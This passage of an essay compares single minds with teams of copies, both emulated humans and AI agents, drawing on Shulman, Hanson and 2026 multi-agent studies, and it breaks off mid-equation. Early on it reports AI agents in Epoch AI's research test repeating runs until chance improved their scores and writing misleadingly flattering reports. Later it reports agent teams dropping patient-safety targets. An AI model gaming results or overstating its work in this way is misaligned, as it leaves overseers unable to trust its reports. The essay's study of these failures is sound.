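In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether current AI can do a whole piece of AI research by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time for experiments and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the human researchers' paper.

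GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by adapting older methods it already knew. Its method also made training much slower, and Epoch AI put the gain at 15% after allowing for the extra time. Fable 5 found no real improvement. When the two models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better and more original than they were.

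Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial copy of the published method, but still fell short of the original result. The models therefore had trouble both thinking of the idea and carrying it out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, though it acknowledges that agents now make progress on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

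The Epoch AI test used one research problem and didn't vary the number of agents or their speed, so it can't be used to estimate λ. But it is relevant to what should count as L. Ems would start with the judgement of the researchers they were copied from, while a thousand copies of an agent that can't yet make a discovery may not equal one researcher who can. The write-ups were also misleading, so Epoch AI's staff had to check every result themselves. A thousand such agents would have given them a thousand times as much to check, at human speed.

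## What shared goals add to a group of copies

Ems might need as much checking as the agents in Epoch AI's test. A thousand ems with private ambitions might exaggerate their results, hide mistakes or leave the dull work to each other. A single kilo-em has no colleagues to compete with, but a group might do nearly as well if all its members wanted the same thing.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, thinks the gains would go well beyond cheaper supervision. Members of a superorganism put its aims before their own survival, so they don't mind if the group copies and deletes them freely. He describes several ways the group could use this willingness.

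### What a superorganism could do

People work much better at some times than at others. A superorganism could save a member's state regularly, find the state in which it works best, and start a copy from that state for every short task. When the task ends, so does the copy, and its hardware goes to the next one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For longer jobs, a member would first study the problem, and the group would then save its state and start copies from it to do the pieces. Hanson's spurs work in much the same way.

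Shulman calls this a possible "one-time flat multiplier". Tripling the output of each unit of hardware is like cutting c, the compute per mind, to a third. The group can't repeat the gain once every copy starts at its best. The gain also doesn't favour many minds over one, because a kilo-em could return to its best state between tasks too, if it was willing to forget the last one.

Training experiments could matter more because their gains compound. The group would teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, keep the best as the starting point for the next round, and delete the rest. It could also alter the copies' software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the em impaired or mentally ill, so the method depends on deleting failures and reusing their hardware. If each round raised productivity by 2%,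 fifty rounds would multiply it by about 2.7.

The group would still have to choose between more copies and faster ones. Suppose a course takes a year of an em's time and the group has 1,000 units of compute. In one calendar year it could try 1,000 versions of the course at human speed, or ten successive rounds of 100 versions at ten times human speed. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 about 2.5, so ten rounds of 100 could add up to 25. The real gain would be much smaller, because part of each winner's score is luck and later rounds may have less left to find, but even a seventh of that total would beat the single round of 1,000.

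Some improvements may work only on the em they were tested on. Shulman points out that this would increase a superorganism's lead, because other clans couldn't use its methods.

He also suggests a way to reduce the work of supervision. Copies begin with the motives of the saved state they came from, so the group can examine that one state thoroughly, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. If the tests take 1,000 years of em time and the group then makes a million copies, that is under nine hours of testing per copy. But any flaw the tests miss will be in all million copies.

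The copies' motives may drift apart as they have different experiences. Members of a superorganism could agree to end after a limited time, before their motives diverge, and be replaced by fresh copies of the tested state. This keeps the copies from needing more supervision over time, but it doesn't raise output.

Finally, Shulman expects a superorganism to find it easier to pay for its experiments. Suppose a clan discovers how to make its members twice as productive. If each member copies itself whenever that is profitable, wages fall to the cost of the hardware and the clan keeps little of the discovery's value. Patents might help, but firms would be strongly tempted to run pirated copies, because labour would be a much larger share of their costs than software is today. Members of a superorganism put the group first, so they would limit their own copying without legal enforcement. The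 clan could then spend the extra profit on more experiments, which is the only way the gain would compound. A project that already has money and doesn't sell labour would gain little from this.

### Loyalty or contracts

In his 2011 reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of these gains using few resources. Farmers have long accepted that they could starve if their land didn't provide enough food, and they did so without being devoted to a superorganism. Before making a copy, ems could agree that it would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Ems would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and he thinks applying the same rights within a clan would take few additional resources.

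This argument is convincing for simple jobs. A customer can see whether a plumber's copy has cleared the drain, and the contract can be short. A copy that minds ending in an hour has little reason to work hard, but Hanson's argument requires only ems who accept such deals calmly. Research is harder to put into a contract because the most useful thing a researcher does may be something nobody thought to ask for. Shared goals could be valuable there if they led researchers to do what their contracts left out.

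Hanson doubts that copies with shared goals would reliably coordinate well. He argues that many things besides values affect coordination, and that people can agree perfectly on values and still coordinate badly. For example, two climbers who both want to get down alive can disagree about the route.

He also warns that making minds more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have been fitting human minds to loyal teams for a long time. This point seems weaker. Evolution acted on teammates who had different genes and rival interests, so a team of copies might become more loyal without losing anything.

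### What short-lived copies forget

Deleting copies to protect their loyalty also deletes what they have learned. Hanson expects a group that allows only brief copies of one central em to innovate much less. Suppose every new copy needs a month to catch up on its predecessor's notes. Catching up then uses about 8% of the copies' working time if they are replaced once a year, and half if they are replaced every two months. It also takes longer as the project goes on, because the notes get longer.

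Shulman's own suggestion of saving a new state after an em has studied a problem is a partial answer. The group could let one em learn for a few years, test its loyalty again, and make all new copies from it. But if a hundred copies have each adapted to a different task, and Hanson is right that they can't easily merge, only one of them can be the new starting point. The em with the best average performance across the tasks may be much worse at each one than the copy that specialized in it.

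Hanson linked to his reply in the LessWrong thread about *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, but Shulman didn't answer it there. The paper has no method for combining what different copies learn, so Hanson's objection stands on this point.

### Shared values in larger groups

Hanson's other main objection is that, historically, values have been more alike within one brain than within a family or a species, and within a firm than within a nation. When parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. He suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small file that every part of a system can easily store. Nobody knows whether a mind's values can be separated from the rest of it in that way. Hanson says Shulman's argument shows at most that em organisations would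 be somewhat larger than present ones. In a note added later the same day, he accepts that workers copied from one intensely trained em would find it easier to share values and could coordinate "a bit better".

Copies can be restored to an earlier state, which no family or nation has ever been able to do with its members. Shulman imagines copying one tested state billions of times to staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy, and replacing each copy after a short period of work. He also suggests that two superorganisms that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams, made up of copies from both sides. If the teams were regularly restored to a saved state, they couldn't carry secrets home.

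So Hanson's historical pattern is weak evidence about jobs that a fresh copy can do, such as guarding a door or checking a factory against a fixed list. It's better evidence about jobs that take years of local experience, because copies doing those jobs have to keep their memories, and their values may change as they gain experience. Designing better minds is probably one of these jobs.

Writers on AI have since made claims like Shulman's. Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) argues that copies of one AI, all serving the same person, could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than companies do now. The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) predicts firms that resemble a "unified intelligence", in which millions of copies can each use everything the others learn. That would require a solution to the merging problem, which Shulman's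 paper does not provide.

### Joining two minds

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) consider how engineers might merge minds. They start from the human brain, whose two halves exchange signals through a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. If a surgeon cuts the bundle, each half has its own knowledge, preferences and attention, much like two separate minds. They propose the reverse, joining two brains with at least millions of connections so that they might become one mind that can draw on both sets of memories.

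The brain implants Sotala and Valpola describe had about a hundred electrodes, far too few to link two brains. Linking ems is a programming problem, because a connection between neurons in two emulated brains may be no different from a connection within one. The brains would still have to learn what the new signals meant. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to learn to work with an artificial extension of its cortex. Two kilo-ems could get through a year of such learning in under nine hours.

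A merged mind could notice things that its members would miss. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist and a physicist who don't know of a connection between their fields. To find it by talking, one of them would have to explain the relevant idea at length without knowing it was relevant. If they shared a memory, either could come across the connection while thinking about something else.

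Joining two brains directly would probably leave them with a single focus of attention, so they could no longer work on two things at once. Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer a design in which several trains of thought share one memory. Each would change the same stored connections as it learned, so the others could use what it learned. If this worked, it would answer Hanson's objection about copies that have adapted to different tasks. Nobody has tried it, and changes from many trains of thought might interfere with each other.

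The design also makes it harder to distinguish N from c in the formula C = N × s × c. Ten ems that merge completely are one mind that needs ten times the compute (N = 1, c = 10), while ten that exchange an occasional memory are still ten minds. Between these cases, the number of minds depends on how much information passes between the ems and how quickly. Merged ems also have to be closer together than ems that only talk to each other. To match the delay between neurons in a brain, merged kilo-ems would need to exchange signals in about a microsecond, and light travels only 300 metres in that time.

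Merging might also solve the problem of trust, since a mind can't easily shirk at its own expense or betray itself. But the members have to trust each other before they merge, and an enemy could send a deliberately flawed mind to join the group. People may also agree less than they think. In another of Sotala and Valpola's examples, two minds merge to promote communism and then discover that one wants Leninism and the other Maoism. Copies of one em would probably have less trouble, because they start with the same preferences and wiring.

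### Identical agents make identical choices

Today's AI agents work a little like Shulman's short-lived copies. The agents in a team usually start from the same trained model, and each ends after doing its task. Experiments with them can therefore show whether similar minds coordinate easily, although an AI model isn't a brain emulation.

Similar agents can do worse as a group because they make the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave groups of agents jobs to run on two simulated servers. In the key test, nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to submit it. One server could finish six more jobs, and the other could finish two. All nine agents saw the same record, which showed that the larger server was working again after a failure, but they couldn't see each other's choices.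 With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, every agent chose the larger server. It finished six jobs, three agents missed the deadline, and the other server went unused.

Ezaki and colleagues told each agent to complete its own job, so the agents had no common goal. But a common goal alone wouldn't have been enough. Agents with the same information and the same way of thinking all choose the larger server with the same probability. Even at the best probability, about 74%, they finish 7.4 jobs on average instead of eight. Copies of a completely devoted em would face the same limit if they couldn't communicate or tell themselves apart.

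Giving each agent a different number, with no instructions for using it, raised the average number of jobs finished from 6.0 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all nine agents received the same number, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged only 5.1. Different numbers didn't help Haiku 5.5, whose agents all kept choosing the larger server. Ems could avoid the problem by agreeing, before they are copied, that copies one to seven will use one server and copies eight and nine the other. That is easy when they foresee the choice, but research often involves choices nobody foresaw.

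### A team with a common task

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the agents common goals. They compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, a project manager and eight programmers. In one test, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the experiment measured which goal the agents would give up. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one discharged, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

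Teams gave up much more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only five and one for the two weaker models. In a second test, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So teams of stronger models were not consistently better or worse at acting like a single agent.

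The transcripts suggest why. The manager gave each programmer one module, and the programmers couldn't message each other. The teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis test, these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the difference in safety, but the link was weaker in the news test.

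Group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anybody's files. This safety lead accounted for most of the increase in testing and fixing, while the written requirements seem to have made the programmers' individual decisions more cautious. When Srinivasan and colleagues had teams of Opus 4.1 agents write consulting proposals, adding an ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's.

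These results support Hanson's claim that people can agree on values and still coordinate badly. The programmers did what their assignments required, as they might have done under contract. The hope was that shared goals would also lead workers to deal with problems outside their assignments, but in these teams they often didn't. Ems copied from an experienced engineer would probably know to test the whole program, although human organisations fail in this way too. However, the remedy required giving only one programmer in eight a wider job. All five models came from Anthropic, so other models might behave differently.

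### One agent each, or one for everyone

Copies of a model can also work for people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers competing to get their changes into a release before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups ordering food or booking trips together. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, when the agents in a team could message each other. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good. The other figures are percentages of the best achievable result.

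| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | better than one agent for everyone, with four or eight users |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

Larger teams did worse with the computing budget, partly because many agents did nothing. As the team grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An extra agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by their value made up for this in teams of four and eight, but not in the largest teams.

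The software release is the clearest evidence that shared goals help. Left to themselves, the agents rarely merged the most valuable changes first. When Paliskara and colleagues gave every Opus 5 agent the release manager's order of priority, the team did about as well without a leader as with one. A ranked list is much more specific than a general wish for the project to succeed, and it specifies when each agent should give way to another. The programmers in the sepsis test had no instructions about that.

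The single agent also had an advantage unrelated to goals, because it received all the information in one place. At the clinic, GPT-5.6 Sol's team handled 93% of urgent cases successfully when each patient gave all the facts in one call, close to the single agent's 97%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the team's success rate fell to 57%, while the single agent's was 93%. Messaging between agents didn't always help. Opus 5's team succeeded 81% of the time when its agents relied on shared patient notes and couldn't message each other, and 70% of the time when they could.

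In the food and travel scenarios, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the team's order had nearly always received the request but had read it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5's teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they tried again without the check. Ems who agreed about everything would still have to wait for each other's messages and read them, which would slow the group in any race with a single fast mind.

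## Single AI agents and teams compared on equal compute

Dividing work among a team saves time, but exchanging messages takes time. Nobody can measure the net effect for ems yet, but researchers can for AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Researchers can give the same task to one copy of a model or to a thousand, and measure the compute each arrangement uses.

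A fair comparison should use the same model for every agent, because a team that includes a stronger model may win for that reason alone. It should also give both sides the same total compute, which most studies measure in tokens and some in dollars. Elapsed time should be reported separately, because ten agents writing 10,000 tokens each can finish in a tenth of the time that a single agent takes to write 100,000 at the same speed.

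That delay would matter less for ems if hardware could speed them up cheaply. A test that holds tokens equal and ignores elapsed time would then roughly compare one fast em with a group of slow ones. Elapsed time matters more for current AI, where speedups are more limited. Anthropic's fast mode, for example, is at most 2.5 times as fast as its standard service.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

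Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the simplest kind of team, the agents worked alone and a final step put their answers together without comparing them. In the second, the agents debated until they agreed. In the third, a manager divided up the work and checked the results. The fourth also had a manager, but the workers could talk to each other. Prompts and tools were the same throughout.

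| Task | Single agent's score | Teams' scores, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 57% to 81% higher |
| Web research | 32% | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Office tasks | 63% | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 19% lower to 2% higher |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 2% to 15% lower |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 39% to 70% lower |

The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One could read news about regulation while another read a company's official filings and a third studied the effects on its operations. A single agent ran the same kinds of searches one after another, and its research was too narrow.

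In the Minecraft tasks, agents had to make objects from raw materials. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A managed team split this into three jobs for three agents. Two of the jobs were useless, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the materials. The team then spent its effort on messages about a three-step task.

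Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents. Kim and colleagues' most robust statistical finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. This is partly because higher scores leave less room for proportional gains, so a score of 35% can nearly triple but one of 57% can't double. A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will help, as the command-line tasks show.

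It is unclear how well the study matched compute. Kim and colleagues write that every arrangement used the same total of reasoning tokens, averaging about 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that single agents had five times as many successes per thousand tokens as teams that had a manager and also let members talk to each other. The two succeeded almost equally often, so these teams would have used nearly five times as many tokens. If so, the Minecraft results are stronger evidence against dividing serial work than they appear, because the teams did worse with more compute. The financial results are weaker evidence for teams, because extra searching may explain some of the gain.

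The teams may not have saved much time. A single agent took about seven turns per task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Three agents that debated took 26 turns between them, or nearly nine each. Kim and colleagues fit a curve to the totals for n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The curve gives 157 turns for ten agents, or about 16 each. If every turn takes equally long, ten agents working at the same time would need more than twice as long as one agent working alone. But the curve comes from teams of at most four. When Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents, the best number depended on the model and the kind of team. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

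### One long chain or several short ones

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly. They gave a single agent a limit on thinking tokens, which models use for intermediate reasoning, and divided the same limit among the members of each team. The test questions require linking several facts. For example, finding out where the mother of a film's director was born requires identifying the director, then the mother. The table shows the average share of correct answers across four models and two sets of questions, with a limit of 500 thinking tokens.

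| Arrangement | How it uses the budget | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | A single chain of reasoning | 39% |
| Debate | Two agents answer and then criticise each other | 38% |
| Relay | Each agent takes one step and passes on the result | 38% |
| Roles | Two solvers, a fact finder and a sceptic | 37% |
| Subtasks | Agents work on parts of the question at the same time | 34% |
| Separate attempts | Several agents answer alone and a judge picks one answer | 31% |

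The top few rows differ little. The bottom row is the clearest test of one long chain against several short ones, and the long chain did better for all four models on both sets of questions. This agrees with the result of Mirtaheri and colleagues' two-chain puzzle, where a majority vote among attempts that were too short didn't help.

Teams did score higher in some tests. With only 100 tokens, debating teams averaged 37% and single agents averaged 29%, though Tran and Kiela say this is too few tokens for either to reason usefully. With 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 60% of one set of questions correctly when working alone and 66% in a debate or a relay. Tran and Kiela suspect this is because of how Gemini applies the limit. In a single call it shows far less thinking than the limit allows, so a team that makes several calls gets more thinking under the same nominal limit.

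Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has read and thought, and M the messages that the members of a team pass on. Information theory then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The messages are made from C, so they can't reveal anything about the answer that C doesn't. A summary of a witness statement, similarly, can't contain more evidence than the statement itself. An ideal reasoner with the whole of C would therefore do at least as well as one with only the messages.

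Real models don't make perfect use of the text in their context, especially when it is long or full of irrelevant detail. Tran and Kiela accept that a well-organised team could do better in such cases, because each member deals with less material.

The inequality also covers only the information available, not the work of reasoning from it. For example, the axioms of mathematics already contain everything needed to settle Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, but proving it took more than 350 years. The inequality also doesn't apply directly when each member of a team collects facts that a single agent would not have had time to find, as in the financial tasks.

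### Teams that use more compute

In reports of large gains from teams, the team could often use more compute than the single agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and sends helpers to search the web. On the company's own test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 helpers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

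But agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. When Anthropic analysed scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

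That can still be an advantage. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the lead agent in this system had room for 200,000 tokens. Each helper has its own window, so it can read a lot and send back only what is relevant. The team can then use compute that a single agent might waste. Running three to five helpers in parallel, each using several tools at once, also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

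With a fixed stock of compute, the extra tokens a team uses could instead go to other things, such as four separate attempts by single agents. In a 2026 study, the AI company Cohere asked agents to rebuild 200 programs from scratch, according to @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*, a Japanese trade-press report. The agents could run the original programs and read their documentation, but not see their code. With minimal instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 52.1% of the hidden tests alone and 61.8% as a team. When Cohere told the agents to investigate, then write, then check, the single agent rose to 57.7% and the team only to 63.1%. Better instructions closed almost half the gap, and the teams cost four to seven times as much as the single agent.

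Nearly all the benefit came from using helpers in the investigation stage. Teams that used helpers only for that stage scored 63.6% and cost $249 for the whole test, while teams that used them for every stage scored 63.2% and cost $510. Each helper ran the original program about seven times, so adding helpers gave the leader more information about what the program did. When the helpers used a cheaper model, the score rose from 59.6% with two helpers to 61.8% with 16. Using more than four helpers to write or check the code slightly lowered the score. Adding helpers to the writing stage only split the plan into smaller pieces and provided no new information.

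These results suggest that a project should divide exploration among many minds and give design to a few. They also fit Hanson's view that fast ems are most useful where tasks closely affect each other.

Adding agents can slow a project down as well as increase the compute it uses. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens teams of different sizes used to build web applications. Total tokens kept rising with team size, but tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and then rose. If all the agents write at the same speed and rarely wait, tokens per agent roughly track elapsed time, so teams of about eight would finish soonest. The rise in tokens per agent beyond that size probably comes from coordination.

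A team can also save money by using weaker models for easier work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Claude Fable 5, directing cheaper Sonnet 5 helpers, reached 96% of its solo performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. This saving comes from lowering c in the formula C = N × s × c for part of the work, so it isn't evidence that several copies of one mind beat a single copy.

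### A thousand agents on one proof

Some of the largest teams of 2026 worked on formal proofs, which are written as code so that a computer can check every step. In September, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. They used about six billion output tokens and produced 13 million lines of code. One researcher occasionally advised them on what to do next.

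Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and others could look up which statements still needed a proof. Only about 7% of the substantive code in the finished proof came from the failed attempts.

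*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher in charge. One agent led the other 999 as its helpers, and the team had 60 statements to prove, a shared database and a store for finished code. It completed the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first run, and used a third as many output tokens.

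The second run also used a newer model and started with 47 smaller results from the first proof, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size. It does show that a much larger team can work without being overwhelmed by messages. The agents mostly coordinated through the database, where they claimed tasks and left notes, so few had to message each other directly.

iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian account of the experiment, gives more detail about how the work went. In the first ten minutes the leader set up five database tables for tasks, plans, notes and finished work. It assigned the statements to groups of 16 or 17 agents. After about 27 minutes they had proved three, so the leader put aside the 47 that looked too hard and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten. Proving those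 ten took about 70 minutes, and the team then returned to the harder ones.

The agents did not finish proving one statement, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, until hour 28.4. One agent had earlier put the chance of finishing it at less than 1%. Once the team had proved almost everything else, the leader assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they broke it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep. The team proved the final theorem 18 minutes after finishing Langlands–Tunnell. As in Amdahl's law, the piece that was hardest to divide set the finishing time, but the agents divided even that piece much further than their original plan had.

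A single agent could not have produced the second run's output of about two billion tokens in 28.7 hours. Writing 100 tokens a second without stopping, it would need 231 days, or about 93 days at 2.5 times that speed. A single agent might need fewer tokens because it wouldn't duplicate other agents' work, but even at the higher speed it would have to use less than a seventieth as many to finish in the same time. For present AI, then, a large team is the only way to put this much compute into one project in about a day.

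Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents at the company Axiom Math used a similar method to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of checked code. Axiom gave the agents a loose hierarchy, and they found many of their own tasks to do in parallel.

Teams of agents have also built large programs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler for $20,000. A compiler translates source code into programs a computer can run. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 agents built a prototype operating system in eight days.

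### Why formal proofs divide well

Agents can work on a formal proof in parallel even though each result depends on earlier ones, because an agent can use an earlier result before it is proved if it knows its exact statement. Suppose theorem C follows from B, and B follows from A. Once the team has written down the three statements, one agent can prove that A implies B while another proves that B implies C and a third proves A. Prove2Me kept statements and proofs in separate files for this reason, among others. Choosing the right statements is still serial work, as is revising them if one turns out to be false or too weak.

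Each statement also tells an agent exactly what to do. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but do badly as long-lived equals with no hierarchy. Teams that write software have more trouble because two modules can each match their descriptions and still not work together.

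Automatic checking also helps. Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so agents don't have to trust or read each other's work. It also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. If one attempt at a hard step has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one correct proof, and Lean will identify it. By contrast, a judge in Tran and Kiela's experiment had to guess which of several answers was right, and human staff had to check every result in Epoch AI's test of automated AI research.

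Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the statement it proves is the one people meant. The Tom's Guide article *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where hundreds of separate agents work on open problems and Lean checks their proofs. Some agents produced valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic could compare the final statement with one in Lean's standard library. A project to design a better mind would have no such reference, and it would be hard to write down in advance what each part of the mind should do.

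The agents in both Fermat runs also had a proof to follow, a simplified version of the one that the mathematician Andrew Wiles published in 1995. The original discovery was much harder to divide among workers. Wiles spent a year trying to repair a gap that a reviewer had found in his first version, initially alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had earlier discarded would work. A thousand helpers might have found this sooner by trying every discarded idea, but only if they could have recognised which one was worth pursuing.

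Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks the agents' proof reveals nothing new about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The proof is good evidence that a large team can carry out a known plan quickly, but much weaker evidence that such a team could find the plan.

Formal proof may make discovery somewhat easier to divide among agents, though. Anthropic writes that Claude seems to use partial formal proofs to test its ideas when working on new results. A team could test many possible lemmas at once this way and drop the ones that fail, even if one mind had to decide how the rest fit together.

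### Differences between agents and ems

The distinction between serial and parallel work should carry over to ems, because it depends on the task. An em, like an AI agent, has to identify a director before looking for the director's mother. But other results depend on weaknesses specific to current models.

Memory is probably the most important of these. Anthropic's research team had an advantage partly because each helper had its own context window. Ems would remember years of work as people do, so a single em would need helpers less to keep track of what it had read. But human memory is imperfect too, and a kilo-em on a project of several centuries might gain from assistants who each remember one part of it well.

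Ems could also divide a task with less loss than the teams in these experiments. Cohere's helpers saw only the subtask they were given. A copy of an em starts with everything the original knew (the whole of C, in Tran and Kiela's terms), including half-formed ideas that the original couldn't have put into a message. Information is lost later, when the copies have to report back in words. Kim and colleagues point out that teamwork might involve less overhead if AI models could share their internal states directly instead of writing text, and linked ems might benefit similarly.

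Copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, as copies of one em would. Kim and colleagues found little benefit from mixing different models, which is a natural remedy. Among the 13 mixed teams on the web research task, those with a manager scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored two points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. These results may understate what a varied group of ems could do, because the mixed teams often combined strong models with weak ones, whereas an owner could choose ems who are all excellent and have different educations.

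The controlled tests are also very short. The average attempt in Kim and colleagues' study used 4,800 tokens, or roughly 25 minutes of human speech at about three-quarters of a word per token. The second Fermat run used about 400,000 times as many. On a 25-minute task, explaining the problem to a colleague can take longer than solving it, so these tests probably understate how well teams would do on a project that lasts for years. Short tests also end before a single agent can get stuck in one approach, which might be its main weakness on a long project.

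## Self-improvement with pooled and divided compute

The agents in these comparisons did not become more capable during a task. But a project that finds ways to run its AI researchers on less compute can run more of them, and they can look for further savings. A project that starts with more compute might therefore keep extending its lead, or the others might catch up as further savings become harder to find.

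### Shulman's growth equation

Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, described this loop with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving the design of ems (so s isn't the speedup here). The hardware, h, stays fixed in the short run. The efficiency, e, is the effective number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. Each researcher adds one researcher-year per year to the stock:

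ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman didn't specify e(s). A simple choice is e = k × s^p, where k is a constant and p is the number of times efficiency doubles when the stock of research doubles. If s₀ is the starting stock and p isn't 1, the solution is

s(t) = [s₀^(1−p) + (1 − p) × h × k × t]^(1/(1−p))

If p is below 1, each doubling of the stock takes longer than the last. If p is exactly 1, the stock doubles at regular intervals. If p is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the stock grows towards infinity at the time

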